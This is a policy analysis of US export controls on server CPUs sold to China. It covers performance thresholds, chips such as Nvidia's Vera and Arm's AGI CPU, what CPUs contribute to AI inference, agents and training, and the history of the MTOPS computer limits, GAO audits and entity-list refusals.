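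Customers initially planned to test Vera only in their data centres outside China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia preps to sell its Vera CPUs into China* suggests that they wanted to avoid attention from Beijing, which was discouraging purchases of American chips. (It also describes the 300 servers as already in testing, whereas Reuters reported only a planned order.) Wanting to avoid Beijing's attention fits the US rules, because using Vera abroad would not remove the licence requirement if it were a 3A090.a chip. That requirement applies to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate.

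Nvidia began delivering Vera around the start of September. *Nvidia begins shipping Vera CPU for AI data centres* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes chief executive Jensen Huang as saying the chip was "on its way to customers", but notes that the company did not name the customers or disclose quantities. The announcement therefore does not show that any Chinese company had received the chip, in China or abroad.

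On 8 September 2026 Arm announced that the computer maker Lenovo and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, would deploy Arm's AGI CPU in China, according to Caixin's *ARM的自研AI CPU获联想、字节跳动两大中国客户 智能体时代CPU格局如何变化？* (2026). Volcano Engine had already launched its first agent sandboxes using the chip. These isolated environments let agents run programs without affecting other systems. ByteDance must therefore have had access to at least some AGI CPUs, though Caixin does not give their number or location. Arm gave no timetable for the wider deployment and no details of the agreements.

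Accounts differ on when the chip became available. According to Caixin, Haas said in late July that several customers had received the first AGI CPUs, but Wang (2026), in *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028*, reported on 30 July that Arm was preparing to ship by the end of the year. The first deliveries may have been early test units, with larger shipments to follow. In October, Arm (2026) was presenting complete server racks built around the chip.

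Haas was thus speaking about a product that his company was about to sell to Chinese customers and that 3A090 probably does not cover. To restrict it, BIS would need to lower the TPP threshold far below its current level, limit something other than arithmetic performance, or control particular buyers or uses. A threshold of 200 would cover the AGI CPU even by the lowest estimate of its TPP. But it would also cover Xeons with AMX switched off, including both chips in the table, and many other server CPUs without any matrix unit.

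### Switching off the matrix unit

A manufacturer whose CPU exceeds the thresholds can sell a weaker version in China, as Nvidia did with its GPUs. CSET expected Intel and AMD to do this quickly by disabling vector or matrix circuits. Intel had already made reduced versions of its Gaudi accelerators for China, which accounted for 27% of its revenue in 2023. The practice continues in AI accelerators. *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips* (James, 2026) reports that Qualcomm's Dragonfly range will include weaker models that comply with the export limits.

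Disabling AMX, the matrix unit, is by far the least disruptive way to lower a Xeon's TPP. It reduces the TPP to one eighth, which leaves even the 6980P at about 840, little more than half of the lowest threshold. Ordinary software runs as before because it does not use the matrix unit, and AI software usually checks for one and uses the vector units if it is missing. Intel could instead reduce the clock speed, but this would slow every program on the chip, and the 6980P would have to run below about 2.3 GHz to leave the higher level and below about 1.15 GHz to bring its TPP under 2,400.

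How long such a limit lasts depends on how the manufacturer imposes it. Intel's Alder Lake processors for personal computers, introduced in 2021, had large cores with 512-bit vector units and small cores without them, and Intel decided not to support the 512-bit units. It first disabled them through microcode, updatable instructions inside the processor that control how it carries out a program's commands. Later it fused them off, according to CSET. Fuses are tiny connections on the chip that the manufacturer can permanently alter before sale. Chipmakers routinely use them to turn one die design into several products, for example by disabling faulty cores. No software update can restore a physically broken connection, and fusing doesn't require a new chip design.

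Nvidia's attempt to limit cryptocurrency mining in 2021 depended much more on software. Miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers could not get them, so Nvidia made the GeForce RTX 3060 detect the calculations used to mine Ethereum and run them at about half speed. It later extended the limit to other cards. Within weeks of the first launch, Nvidia accidentally lifted the limit on some cards, and by mid-2022 miners could get full speed from most of the limited models.

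Mining uses the same circuits as games, so Nvidia had to leave them working and program the card to limit only mining software. Intel removed the 512-bit units for every use, so it did not have to distinguish between programs. A matrix unit is also a separate part of a CPU, so a manufacturer can disable it permanently without harming a hospital's database. It could not disable the ordinary cores that run an AI agent's programs, because the database needs them too.

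This makes a fused-off matrix unit more credible for export control than a microcode setting. An independent laboratory could check that a sample of chips no longer accepts matrix instructions, but it would also need evidence that the change was permanent. BIS's wording leaves some doubt about circuits disabled only by software, because the "maximum value theoretically possible" arguably includes them.

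The reduced chip would lose much of its value for some AI work and very little for other kinds. Intel measured matrix multiplication about 7.8 times faster with AMX than without it, on a pre-production server with two Xeons. When a model processes a long prompt, it can use each weight for thousands of word fragments at once, so arithmetic speed matters most. A dense model with 80 billion eight-bit weights needs about 160 billion operations per fragment, or about 640 trillion for a prompt of 4,000 fragments. At its theoretical maximum speed, a 6980P would need about 0.8 seconds with AMX and about six seconds without it.

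When the 6980P writes an answer for a single user, however, memory bandwidth limits it to about ten fragments a second, even with the fastest memory it supports. The arithmetic for this takes less than 2% of the chip's theoretical capacity without AMX. A Xeon with its AMX matrix unit fused off could therefore satisfy the TPP limit and still answer that user at almost the same speed.

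## What CPUs contribute to AI work

A CPU can replace an accelerator by doing the neural network's arithmetic, as a Xeon does when it runs a model on its own. This requires fast arithmetic and fast memory. A CPU can also complement accelerators by preparing their data, scheduling their work and running the programs that agents use, none of which requires it to be good at multiplying matrices.

### Memory bandwidth and the speed of an answer

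Language models write in tokens, the word fragments of the earlier examples. A token can be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark, and four tokens make roughly three English words. Because a chip serving a single user reads all of a dense model's weights for each token, its speed has an upper bound:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

For a model with 70 billion eight-bit weights, which take up 70 gigabytes, the bound is:

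| Chip | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Tokens per second, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Arm AGI CPU | 845 | 12 |
| Nvidia Vera | 1,200 | 17 |
| Nvidia H200 | 4,800 | 69 |

People read about four words a second, so 12 tokens a second is fast enough for someone reading the answer as it appears, but slow for an agent, which may write thousands of tokens that nobody reads. An agent that writes 20,000 tokens needs at least 28 minutes on the AGI CPU and about five on the H200.

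When a CPU runs an AI model, its speed is usually limited by how fast it can read memory rather than how fast it can do arithmetic. An eight-bit weight takes up one byte, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) assumes an ordinary CPU that performs about a trillion operations a second and reads 50 gigabytes a second. That CPU could perform 20 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but the model needs only two.

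Serving several users together raises the number of operations the chip performs for each byte of weights, from two for one user to 20 for ten. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the achievable speed as the lower of the chip's peak arithmetic speed and its bandwidth multiplied by the operations per byte. By this rule, arithmetic starts to limit a Xeon 6980P at about 60 simultaneous users without its AMX matrix unit, and at about 500 with it. The real numbers are lower, partly because the chip also reads the model's stored record of each user's conversation, which users cannot share.

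Real programs also run far below the theoretical arithmetic speed. *LIA* (2025) measured 40 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a sixth-generation Xeon with AMX, while the 6980P should theoretically reach about 420 trillion. *DualPace* (2026) found that AMX's measured speed was up to nine times that of the vector units, which implies about 4.4 trillion operations a second without AMX. At that rate, arithmetic speed would limit the chip when it served about five or more users. Fusing off the matrix unit would therefore barely affect a single user but could seriously hurt a company serving the public.

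Accelerators also fall short of their peak memory bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured small models, with seven to eight billion weights, serving one user at a time. Nvidia's L4 used 81% of its peak bandwidth, but the much faster H100 used only 27%. For models of this size, comparing peak bandwidths overstates the advantage of the fastest accelerators about threefold.

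CPUs can also be designed for much higher bandwidth. *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* (2025) reports up to 7 terabytes per second for Microsoft's Azure HBv5 servers. Each server has four custom AMD CPUs with high-bandwidth memory, so each CPU gets about 1,750 gigabytes per second. That is enough for 25 tokens a second with the 70-gigabyte model. It also exceeds the limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second that Intel described to its Chinese customers in 2025.

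### Large models on CPUs and gaming cards

Many of the largest open models use a mixture-of-experts design, which suits CPUs better than a dense design does. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token. In eight-bit format, the weights take up 671 gigabytes of memory, but the computer reads only about 37 gigabytes for each token.

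CPU servers can hold a large model's weights in cheaper memory than accelerators use. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) puts ordinary server memory at about $3 a gigabyte and high-bandwidth memory at about $30. At those prices, the memory for R1's weights costs about $2,000 in a CPU server and about $20,000 in accelerators.

The team, from Tsinghua University and a Chinese chip company, used a server with two AMD EPYC 9355 CPUs and two RTX 5090 gaming cards. The CPUs store the experts and do their arithmetic while R1 generates text, and the cards handle the parts of the model that every token uses. With its original weights, R1 generated 21.5 tokens a second for one user, and about 20 in conversations of 32,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues treat 20 as the minimum that cloud services aim for. Compressing the weights to about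 four bits each raised the speed to 28 tokens a second, compared with 22 for KTransformers on the same machine. KTransformers is open-source software for splitting a model between CPUs and GPUs, and was created by Tsinghua and the company Approaching.AI, according to LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025).

The server is much slower for each user when several people share it. Two users together received 33.6 tokens a second, but six together received only about 35, or fewer than six each. Different users' tokens need different experts, so the CPUs must read more weights for each additional user. A large data centre serves so many people at once that it can use nearly every expert it reads for several of them.

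Another weakness of CPUs is that they process long prompts slowly. KTransformers, using AMX, processes about 500 prompt tokens a second, and Wang and colleagues estimate that a prompt of 32,000 tokens would take about 100 seconds. Their own system passes the weights through the gaming cards instead and finishes within 30 seconds. But the RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, well above the 4,800 at which gaming cards lose their exemption. Part of the server's performance therefore comes from chips that the United States already controls.

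CPUs contribute much less to training. CSET's researchers knew of hardly any cases in 2024, and KTransformers' documentation describes only a limited form of it. The software can fine-tune DeepSeek-V3, a model the same size as R1, at about 40 tokens a second on a computer with AMX. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model, and LoRA, the method used here, trains only a small set of added weights, but it still needs 70 gigabytes of GPU memory. At 40 tokens a second, a trillion tokens would take about 800 years, and developers train their largest models on many trillions. They could use many computers at once, but an H100 working at half its theoretical speed would still do as much arithmetic as twelve of the Xeons that *LIA* measured.

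### Time and energy in agent tasks

While a CPU runs an agent's search or test, the accelerator has to wait for the result or work on another user's request.

Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, measured how long this takes for five kinds of agent. They used two computers, one with a 64-core Xeon and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000, the other with Nvidia's 72-core Grace CPU and an H200. For four of the agents, the CPU's work accounted for these shares of the total time:

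| Agent's task | CPU's work | Xeon and RTX Pro 6000 | Grace and H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from documents | searching 115 gigabytes of text | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Chemistry, heavy molecules | calculating molecular shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Answering from the web | summarising pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Coding | running programs | 25–38% | up to 65% |

The fifth agent solved mathematical problems with an online calculator, and the model itself took 77% to 88% of the time.

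A faster accelerator finishes its part of a coding task sooner, so the CPU accounts for a larger share of the total time. For heavy molecules, the total time was almost the same on the H200 as on a weaker GPU. A developer who can't buy the best accelerators may lose little speed on tasks like this if they have a good CPU.

The CPU's share of energy use varied just as much. It was 61% for document search, not counting the energy the computer uses when idle, and 11% to 18% for the mathematical agent. For coding, it rose from 10–16% with a few simultaneous tasks to 33% with 128.

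These results probably overstate the CPU's role in the most advanced agents. Raj and colleagues used models of at most 32 billion weights, and a larger model would take longer to do its part of the work. Two of the five authors also work for Intel, which benefits if customers think they need better CPUs.

A separate study of coding agents, *AgentCgroup* (2026), found that the model accounted for 40% to 45% of total time. Running tools took 13% to 24%, and starting up the agent and its isolated environment took 31% to 48%. Start-up time depends heavily on software, so a developer can reduce it without buying new chips.

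### Reinforcement learning in sandboxes

Training through reinforcement learning also uses CPUs. The model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. To train a coding agent, the developer gives each attempt its own sandbox. CPUs run the sandboxes and the tests that determine whether an attempt succeeded.

Two companies have published detailed figures. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's system, which created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026. The runs used up to 432 of Nvidia's B200 accelerators at once. At Amazon's list prices, the sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the accelerators. In a sample from many users, sandboxes used on average 10.5% of the CPU capacity Amazon had reserved for them, because they spend most of their time waiting for the model's next step.

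A task can thus spend more than half its time on a CPU even though CPUs account for a few percent of the bill, because CPU time is cheap and accelerators can work on other attempts in the meantime. But CPUs can still hold up accelerators. In most of the training steps that Yan and colleagues traced, running one set of tests took 8% to 11% of the time, and running two sets took 38%.

DeepSeek's system matters more for export controls because DeepSeek is one of the Chinese developers the controls are meant to slow. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that a single unit of the system has nearly 160 servers with 30,000 CPU cores and runs about three million sandboxes a day. DeepSeek has used the system in training and evaluating its models from V3.2 to V4.1.

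About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use no more than 5% of the CPU capacity they request, so the company puts more sandboxes on each server than it could run if they all used their full request. At its peak, DeepSeek runs 380,000 sandboxes at once, or about 13 per core. Amazon's standard sandbox reserves two processor threads, usually equivalent to a whole core, even while it is idle. The workloads differ, but the comparison suggests that a developer short of CPUs could do considerably more with the same number by sharing cores among sandboxes.

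DeepSeek also saved time by fetching only the files each sandbox needed, instead of complete copies of all the files. In a test with 8,192 sandboxes on ten servers, this cut the job from more than an hour to about 35 minutes.

The test servers had AMD EPYC 9655 CPUs, which have 96 cores and no matrix unit. Each chip has a TPP of about 800 by the method used for the Xeons, half the lowest threshold in 3A090. About 310 of these chips would supply all the cores in one DeepSeek unit. Huang and colleagues mention hundreds of thousands of cores for the wider cluster, which would require a few thousand chips.

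### Demand and shortages in 2026

For most of the AI boom, buyers competed for accelerators and could get CPUs easily, but this changed in 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible*, attributed the surge mainly to AI agents, as Reuters had. By July, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity*, the shortage had reached server CPUs, and suppliers were pushing Chinese cloud and internet companies into long-term commitments. Intel and AMD had reportedly secured such agreements.

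Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told investors in October that the company still could not meet demand for its CPUs in the third quarter. He was pleased with the growth in supply of server CPUs but expected further difficulty meeting demand. Martin (2026), in *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*, reports that Intel's data-centre revenue grew faster than it had in 15 years.

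CPUs are scarce even though sandboxes leave most of their capacity unused. One reason is that many operators reserve capacity for busy moments and do not share it as aggressively as DeepSeek. Servers can also run out of memory before they run out of CPU capacity. One of Amazon's server types has enough CPU capacity for 46 standard sandboxes but enough memory for only 21. Agents also need CPUs when they serve customers, not only during training.

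The shortage would make a control more effective. A Chinese company that lost its supply from Intel or AMD would have trouble finding other new CPUs, and the manufacturers could sell the same chips elsewhere. Both effects would weaken as production caught up with demand.

### The cost of losing new CPUs

TPP measures the arithmetic speed a CPU needs to replace an accelerator, but not memory bandwidth, which often matters more. It measures almost nothing about how well a CPU runs an agent's programs, such as compilers, software tests and web browsers, because these seldom multiply matrices. Their speed depends on the number of cores, the speed of each core and the amount of memory available. Vera and the AGI CPU can therefore suit agents despite their low TPP. BIS could limit CPUs by core count and clock speed, but the same limit would apply to CPUs for banks and online shops.

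If a Chinese developer already short of accelerators lost access to new American CPUs, the loss of CPU inference would be real but modest. On bandwidth alone, matching one H200 takes four Vera chips, which together cost well over $80,000 before discounts. Ten thousand CPUs with the AGI CPU's bandwidth would match about 1,800 H200s when serving users one at a time, and far fewer when serving many users together.

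Accelerators cannot operate without CPUs, but a developer cut off from new CPUs would keep the ones it already owns, so the realistic effect is that it would use older or slower ones. A CPU half as fast doubles the time an agent spends running programs, so a task takes 20% longer if running programs originally took 20% of the time, and 65% longer if it took 65%. During training, the developer can make up for part of the delay by running more attempts in parallel, although each attempt uses memory while it waits.

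Older CPUs are good enough for much of this work. Amazon's cluster includes two server types that it introduced in 2018, alongside newer ones. Better scheduling also helps. Raj and colleagues increased the throughput of a web agent by up to 1.7 times without changing the hardware, mainly by limiting how many CPU-heavy requests ran at once. It is less clear which features of newer CPUs most affect an agent's performance. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) investigates this and notes that current benchmarks for language models do not describe such workloads well.

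It is harder to judge from these measurements whether Chinese-made CPUs would be adequate, because the studies name only processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The main difficulty may be software compatibility rather than speed. In one week of early 2026, DeepSeek's container sandboxes used 11,266 basic software environments and more than 102,000 task-specific additions. A CPU with the same instruction set as Intel's and AMD's could run programs compiled for those chips unchanged, but DeepSeek would have to rebuild or translate many of them for any other CPU.

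## Speed limits on computers before 2006

From the early 1990s until 2006, the United States restricted exports of general-purpose computers according to their theoretical speed. Banks and universities used the same machines as weapons laboratories, which is the difficulty Haas describes for CPUs. Officials kept raising the limit as ordinary processors caught up with it.

### MTOPS and the country tiers

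In 1991 the Commerce Department began rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like today's total processing performance (TPP), an MTOPS rating was calculated from the machine's design and gave more weight to operations on longer numbers. A 64-bit operation counted as one operation, and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds of one.

The licensing limit rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). In January 1996 the Clinton administration replaced the single limit with four tiers of countries. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2 covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and eastern Europe, with a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, with limits of 7,000 MTOPS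 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The United States essentially prohibited sales of fast computers to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya.

A separate anti-terrorism control started at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's 386 processor from the 1980s. The United States therefore controlled exports of ordinary personal computers to a few destinations.

The distinction between civilian and military buyers was hard to enforce. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for the computer maker Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a machine without a licence to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, which later returned it. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons centre and, after two years of negotiations, agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. China refused to allow American inspections of exported computers until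 1998. About 700 inspections were still outstanding in January 2002, though some were for machines no longer fast enough to need a licence.

### A threshold that followed the market

For civilian buyers in tier 3, the limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years:

| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
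| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

From August 2000, the same limit applied to military buyers. Without these increases, the controls would have covered ordinary office computers. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop machines in 2004 had ratings between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

The August 2000 increase shows how officials chose the limit. The fastest mass-market processor was then rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected one rated at 6,100 that autumn. Manufacturers also expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. The administration set the limit just above that, at 28,000. It first identified the computers it thought it could no longer control, and only then considered which military uses the new limit would allow.

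Separate limits on individual microprocessors also rose. In June 2000 the Department of Commerce raised one from 3,500 to 4,500 MTOPS, months before the 6,100-MTOPS chip was due (*Revised Microprocessor Export Rules Announced by Commerce Department*, 2000). In March 2002 the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), as BIS was then called, let civilian buyers in countries such as China receive chips of up to 12,000 MTOPS under a licence exception, up from 6,500.

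Congress tried to slow increases in the speed limits. A law for the 1998 fiscal year required the president to justify each higher limit for tier 3 countries in a report on the availability of such computers abroad, all their potential military uses and the effect on national security.

### The auditors' finding of December 2000

Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), examined both the controls and the president's reports. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system "ineffective" because it controlled single machines. A buyer could link many slower computers, none of which needed a licence, into a cluster that exceeded the limit.

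Commerce's technical advisers reported in May 1999 that people were building clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed this in February 2000. That speed was two and a half times the limit the president announced six months later. By simple multiplication, about 20 of the fastest mass-market processors would reach 70,000 MTOPS. GAO warned that this method overstates a cluster's speed because it leaves out the time the computers spend distributing tasks and exchanging results.

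The necessary skills were also widespread. GAO printed photographs of clusters at Clemson University in South Carolina and at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, although running one was harder than assembling it.

GAO also found that MTOPS was a poor measure of a single machine's performance. The rating depended heavily on clock speed and ignored how fast a processor could access its memory or communicate with other processors. At a 1997 meeting, government and industry experts found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

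The president's reports did not mention that clusters could exceed the new limits. The August 2000 report also covered only 22 military uses, while a study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Forty-seven of these ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the administration was releasing from control.

GAO recommended that Commerce convene a panel of experts to assess alternatives, and that the Defense Department determine what countermeasures the United States needed against countries that gained computing power. Both departments generally agreed with the findings on clustering and MTOPS but rejected the recommendations, saying they were already reviewing similar issues. Neither provided evidence of these reviews when GAO asked. Commerce added that the best countermeasure was to keep the American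 military supplied with advanced computers. In its follow-up on *Export Controls* (2000), GAO counted only the panel recommendation as implemented. The panel met in 2004 and agreed on a replacement for MTOPS.

Two of the twelve ideas that GAO collected from experts resemble later chip controls. One was to restrict the equipment that links computers, but officials and industry representatives thought this nearly impossible because factories around the world made such equipment. The other, from a Defense Department programme, was to control computers by the bandwidth between processor and memory. BIS controlled chips by the speed of their own links in 2022 and by memory bandwidth in 2026. Both are easier to control in an accelerator, where the designer builds them into the product, than in a cluster that a buyer assembles from ordinary parts.

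### The increase to 190,000 MTOPS

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found the justification for the next increase inadequate. The administration had argued that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, rated at about 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no software or market for it. Commerce had relied on what the industry told it and had not formally studied foreign availability.

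The president's report was even weaker in its analysis of security. It did not assess what China or Russia could do with the faster computers. Computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs, and a 2001 Energy Department report had concluded that even 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to Chinese nuclear weapons designers. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the level on the market and on what it believed it could control.

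Few sales depended on the change. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for China.

GAO now put more weight on the drawbacks of clusters. It cited an October 2001 Defense Department study, which found that clusters did not match the overall performance of stand-alone machines from American suppliers. A higher limit would let China buy a finished machine and avoid the trouble of building and running a cluster. The State Department replied that clusters could do the vast majority of the same work, though some might take slightly longer, and that the American weapons laboratories were themselves moving to clusters.

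These positions are compatible. Clustering had largely defeated the control's ability to stop a buyer from completing a calculation at all, which was the State Department's concern. But the limit still had some effect on how much time and effort the buyer would need, which was what GAO was asking about. Neither agency measured the size of that effect.

### What replaced MTOPS

The United States first lifted most speed limits on individual CPUs. *Revision of Export Controls for General Purpose Microprocessors* (2003), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), removed the licence requirement for most destinations. It followed a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls. BIS explained that manufacturers sold these chips in huge numbers for computers and phones, and that it did not want to spend its limited resources on mass-market goods.

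The same rule created a new control on military use. An exporter needed a licence if it knew, or had reason to know, that a 32-bit or wider microprocessor of at least 6,500 MTOPS was for a military use or military buyer in a group of countries that included China and Russia. Applications faced a presumption of denial.

The rule still exists, and the Bureau of Industry and Security widened it in 2014 to cover transfers within a country. The version in force in August 2026, eCFR's *Restrictions on certain exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) of microprocessors*, sets the threshold at five billion floating-point operations a second. A single core of a modern laptop CPU easily exceeds that, so practically any current CPU needs a licence if the exporter knows that it is for the Chinese military.

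For whole computers, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops:

APP = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

Speed here is measured in trillions of floating-point operations per second on numbers of 64 bits or more. "Vector processors" in the formula means those in specialised supercomputers, such as Cray's, not the much shorter vector units inside ordinary CPUs. BIS gave these supercomputer processors three times the weight of other processors because they came closer to their theoretical speed in real programs and mattered more for national security.

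The first threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops, or 2.5 trillion operations a second for a computer with ordinary processors. In setting it, BIS took into account that Chinese clusters of ordinary parts already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. It therefore stopped controlling most of what such clusters could do and concentrated on specialised machines.

BIS left operations on short numbers out of APP because counting them had made cheap processors, which could perform them for sound and video, look up to twice as capable of scientific work as they were. Leaving them out made sense for controlling computers that could simulate weapons, but it makes APP, unlike TPP, a poor measure of a computer's value for AI.

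The Bureau of Industry and Security's most recently announced increase in the APP threshold took effect in March 2023. *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised the threshold from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops because servers with 32 processors were approaching the old limit. The Wassenaar countries expected the new limit to last a few years. A Xeon 6980P reaches about 4 weighted teraflops at its all-core boost speed, so a single computer would need about 18 of them to exceed the limit.

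### Replacing 1,000 H100s with weaker chips

The clustering objection also applies to 3A090, which tests one chip at a time. To match the TPP of 1,000 H100s with chips of TPP 1,599, just below the lowest threshold, a buyer would need:

1,000 × 15,800 ÷ 1,599 ≈ 9,900 chips

The number is higher with CPUs on sale today. It would take about 20,000 of the AMD chips in DeepSeek's test servers, or about 35,000 Arm AGI CPUs, using the higher estimate of their TPP.

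Matching the TPP does not guarantee the same training speed. In the simplest kind of parallel training, each chip has a copy of the model, processes its share of the data and then averages its corrections with those of all the other chips. Each chip sends and receives about the same amount of data regardless of how many chips take part, so ten times as many chips produce about ten times as much total traffic.

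The network has to grow even faster than the number of chips. If each chip has one connection and each switch has 64 ports, two layers of switches can link up to 2,048 chips at full speed, so 1,000 H100s need about 47 switches. Linking 9,900 chips requires a third layer and about 770 switches in total, more than 16 times as many.

The total power used depends on which chips replace the H100s. Weaker chips that were as efficient as the H100 would use about the same power in total, apart from the larger network. CPUs are far less efficient at this arithmetic. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them use up to 0.7 megawatts. The AMD CPUs are rated at 400 watts each, so 20,000 would use about 8 megawatts, more than eleven times as much.

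Programmers also have to divide the work more finely, and some of it cannot be divided. In a training step, for example, 90% of the time might go on work that the chips can share perfectly and 10% on work that has to run on one chip. With ten times as many chips, each a tenth as fast, the shared part takes as long as before but the other part takes ten times as long, so the whole step takes 1.9 times as long. Breakdowns also become more frequent. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 1,000 has a failure about every 44 hours and one of 9,900 about every four and a half hours. Each failure can halt the run and force the engineers to return to the last saved copy of the model.

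In 2000, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that linking computers added 10% to 30% to their cost and that clusters achieved up to about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel machines. Those figures are too old to apply directly to AI, but if the weaker chips achieved a third of the H100s' efficiency, the buyer would need about 30,000 of them rather than 9,900.

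A wealthy buyer could still build such a cluster, so the threshold cannot cap the amount of computing power a buyer can get. It can make that power more expensive, so a buyer with a fixed budget gets less of it. This matters more for AI training than it did for military computing in 2002. At that time, a server with 32 processors could meet almost all of the Defense Department's needs, and a buyer who needed three times as many processors would still have had a small system. Training the largest AI models already takes thousands of accelerators, so replacing each one with ten or thirty weaker chips is a huge undertaking.

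Clustering is much easier for CPUs that run agents' programs. Their sandboxes are mostly independent, so the CPUs don't need a fast network and no programmer has to divide a single calculation. DeepSeek could replace its 96-core CPUs with three times as many 32-core ones and run about as many sandboxes, though the extra chips would need more space, power and administration. A threshold based on each chip's total performance would therefore do little to limit this use. Slower cores would be harder to make up for, because extra chips cannot speed up a test whose steps have to run in order.

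## Controls on buyers, uses, designs and foundries

Besides a chip's speed, a licence requirement can depend on who is buying the chip, what the buyer will do with it, who designed it or which factory makes it. The United States has used all four of these other criteria to restrict CPUs, including some far below the thresholds in 3A090.

### Refusing particular buyers

China's National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016, with 32,000 Intel Xeon CPUs. Another 48,000 Intel chips, called Xeon Phi, did most of the arithmetic. In 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply more of both chips for such projects in China, and then refused Intel's application. The refusal became public in April 2015. By then BIS had added the university and three national supercomputing centres to the Entity List, because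 it believed that Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine served nuclear explosive activities.

Other Chinese companies could still buy the same Xeons, so the refusal did not reduce China's general supply of CPUs, but it did slow this project. The university had planned to roughly double Tianhe-2's theoretical speed in 2015 with Intel's next Xeon Phi. Instead it developed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and the upgraded machine did not enter the world ranking until June 2018. The upgraded machine still used the Intel CPUs the university already had.

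Meanwhile another Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, had taken first place in June 2016. It had 40,960 Chinese-designed processors with 260 cores each, and it ran the ranking's standard test at 93 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second), compared with 34 for Tianhe-2. The timing casts doubt on the common claim that TaihuLight proves the refusal backfired. The Sunway line had already produced a supercomputer with Chinese processors in 2011, and the 14 months between April 2015 and June 2016 were too short to design, manufacture and install 40,960 new processors. The refusal may have brought the programme more money and political support, though nobody has measured how much. TaihuLight was also a less complete substitute than its ranking suggested, because it was slower than Tianhe-2 on a second test that depends more on memory.

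The Huawei case involved much more ordinary chips. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, but the Commerce Department had licensed Intel to sell it laptop CPUs. In April 2024 Huawei launched a laptop with Intel's new Core Ultra 9, and Republican lawmakers objected. The department withdrew the licence in May, along with one that let Qualcomm sell Huawei phone chips. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, explained that the department would revoke an existing licence if it discovered that the chip "had AI capabilities", BTW Media reported.

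That processor had little AI capability. Intel advertised about 34 trillion eight-bit operations a second for the whole chip, including its graphics and neural processors, which gives a TPP of about 270, a sixth of the lowest threshold in 3A090. Because Huawei was on the Entity List, the department did not need to show that the chip was fast. The withdrawal hurt Huawei's laptop business, but anyone in China could still buy a laptop with the same chip from another manufacturer.

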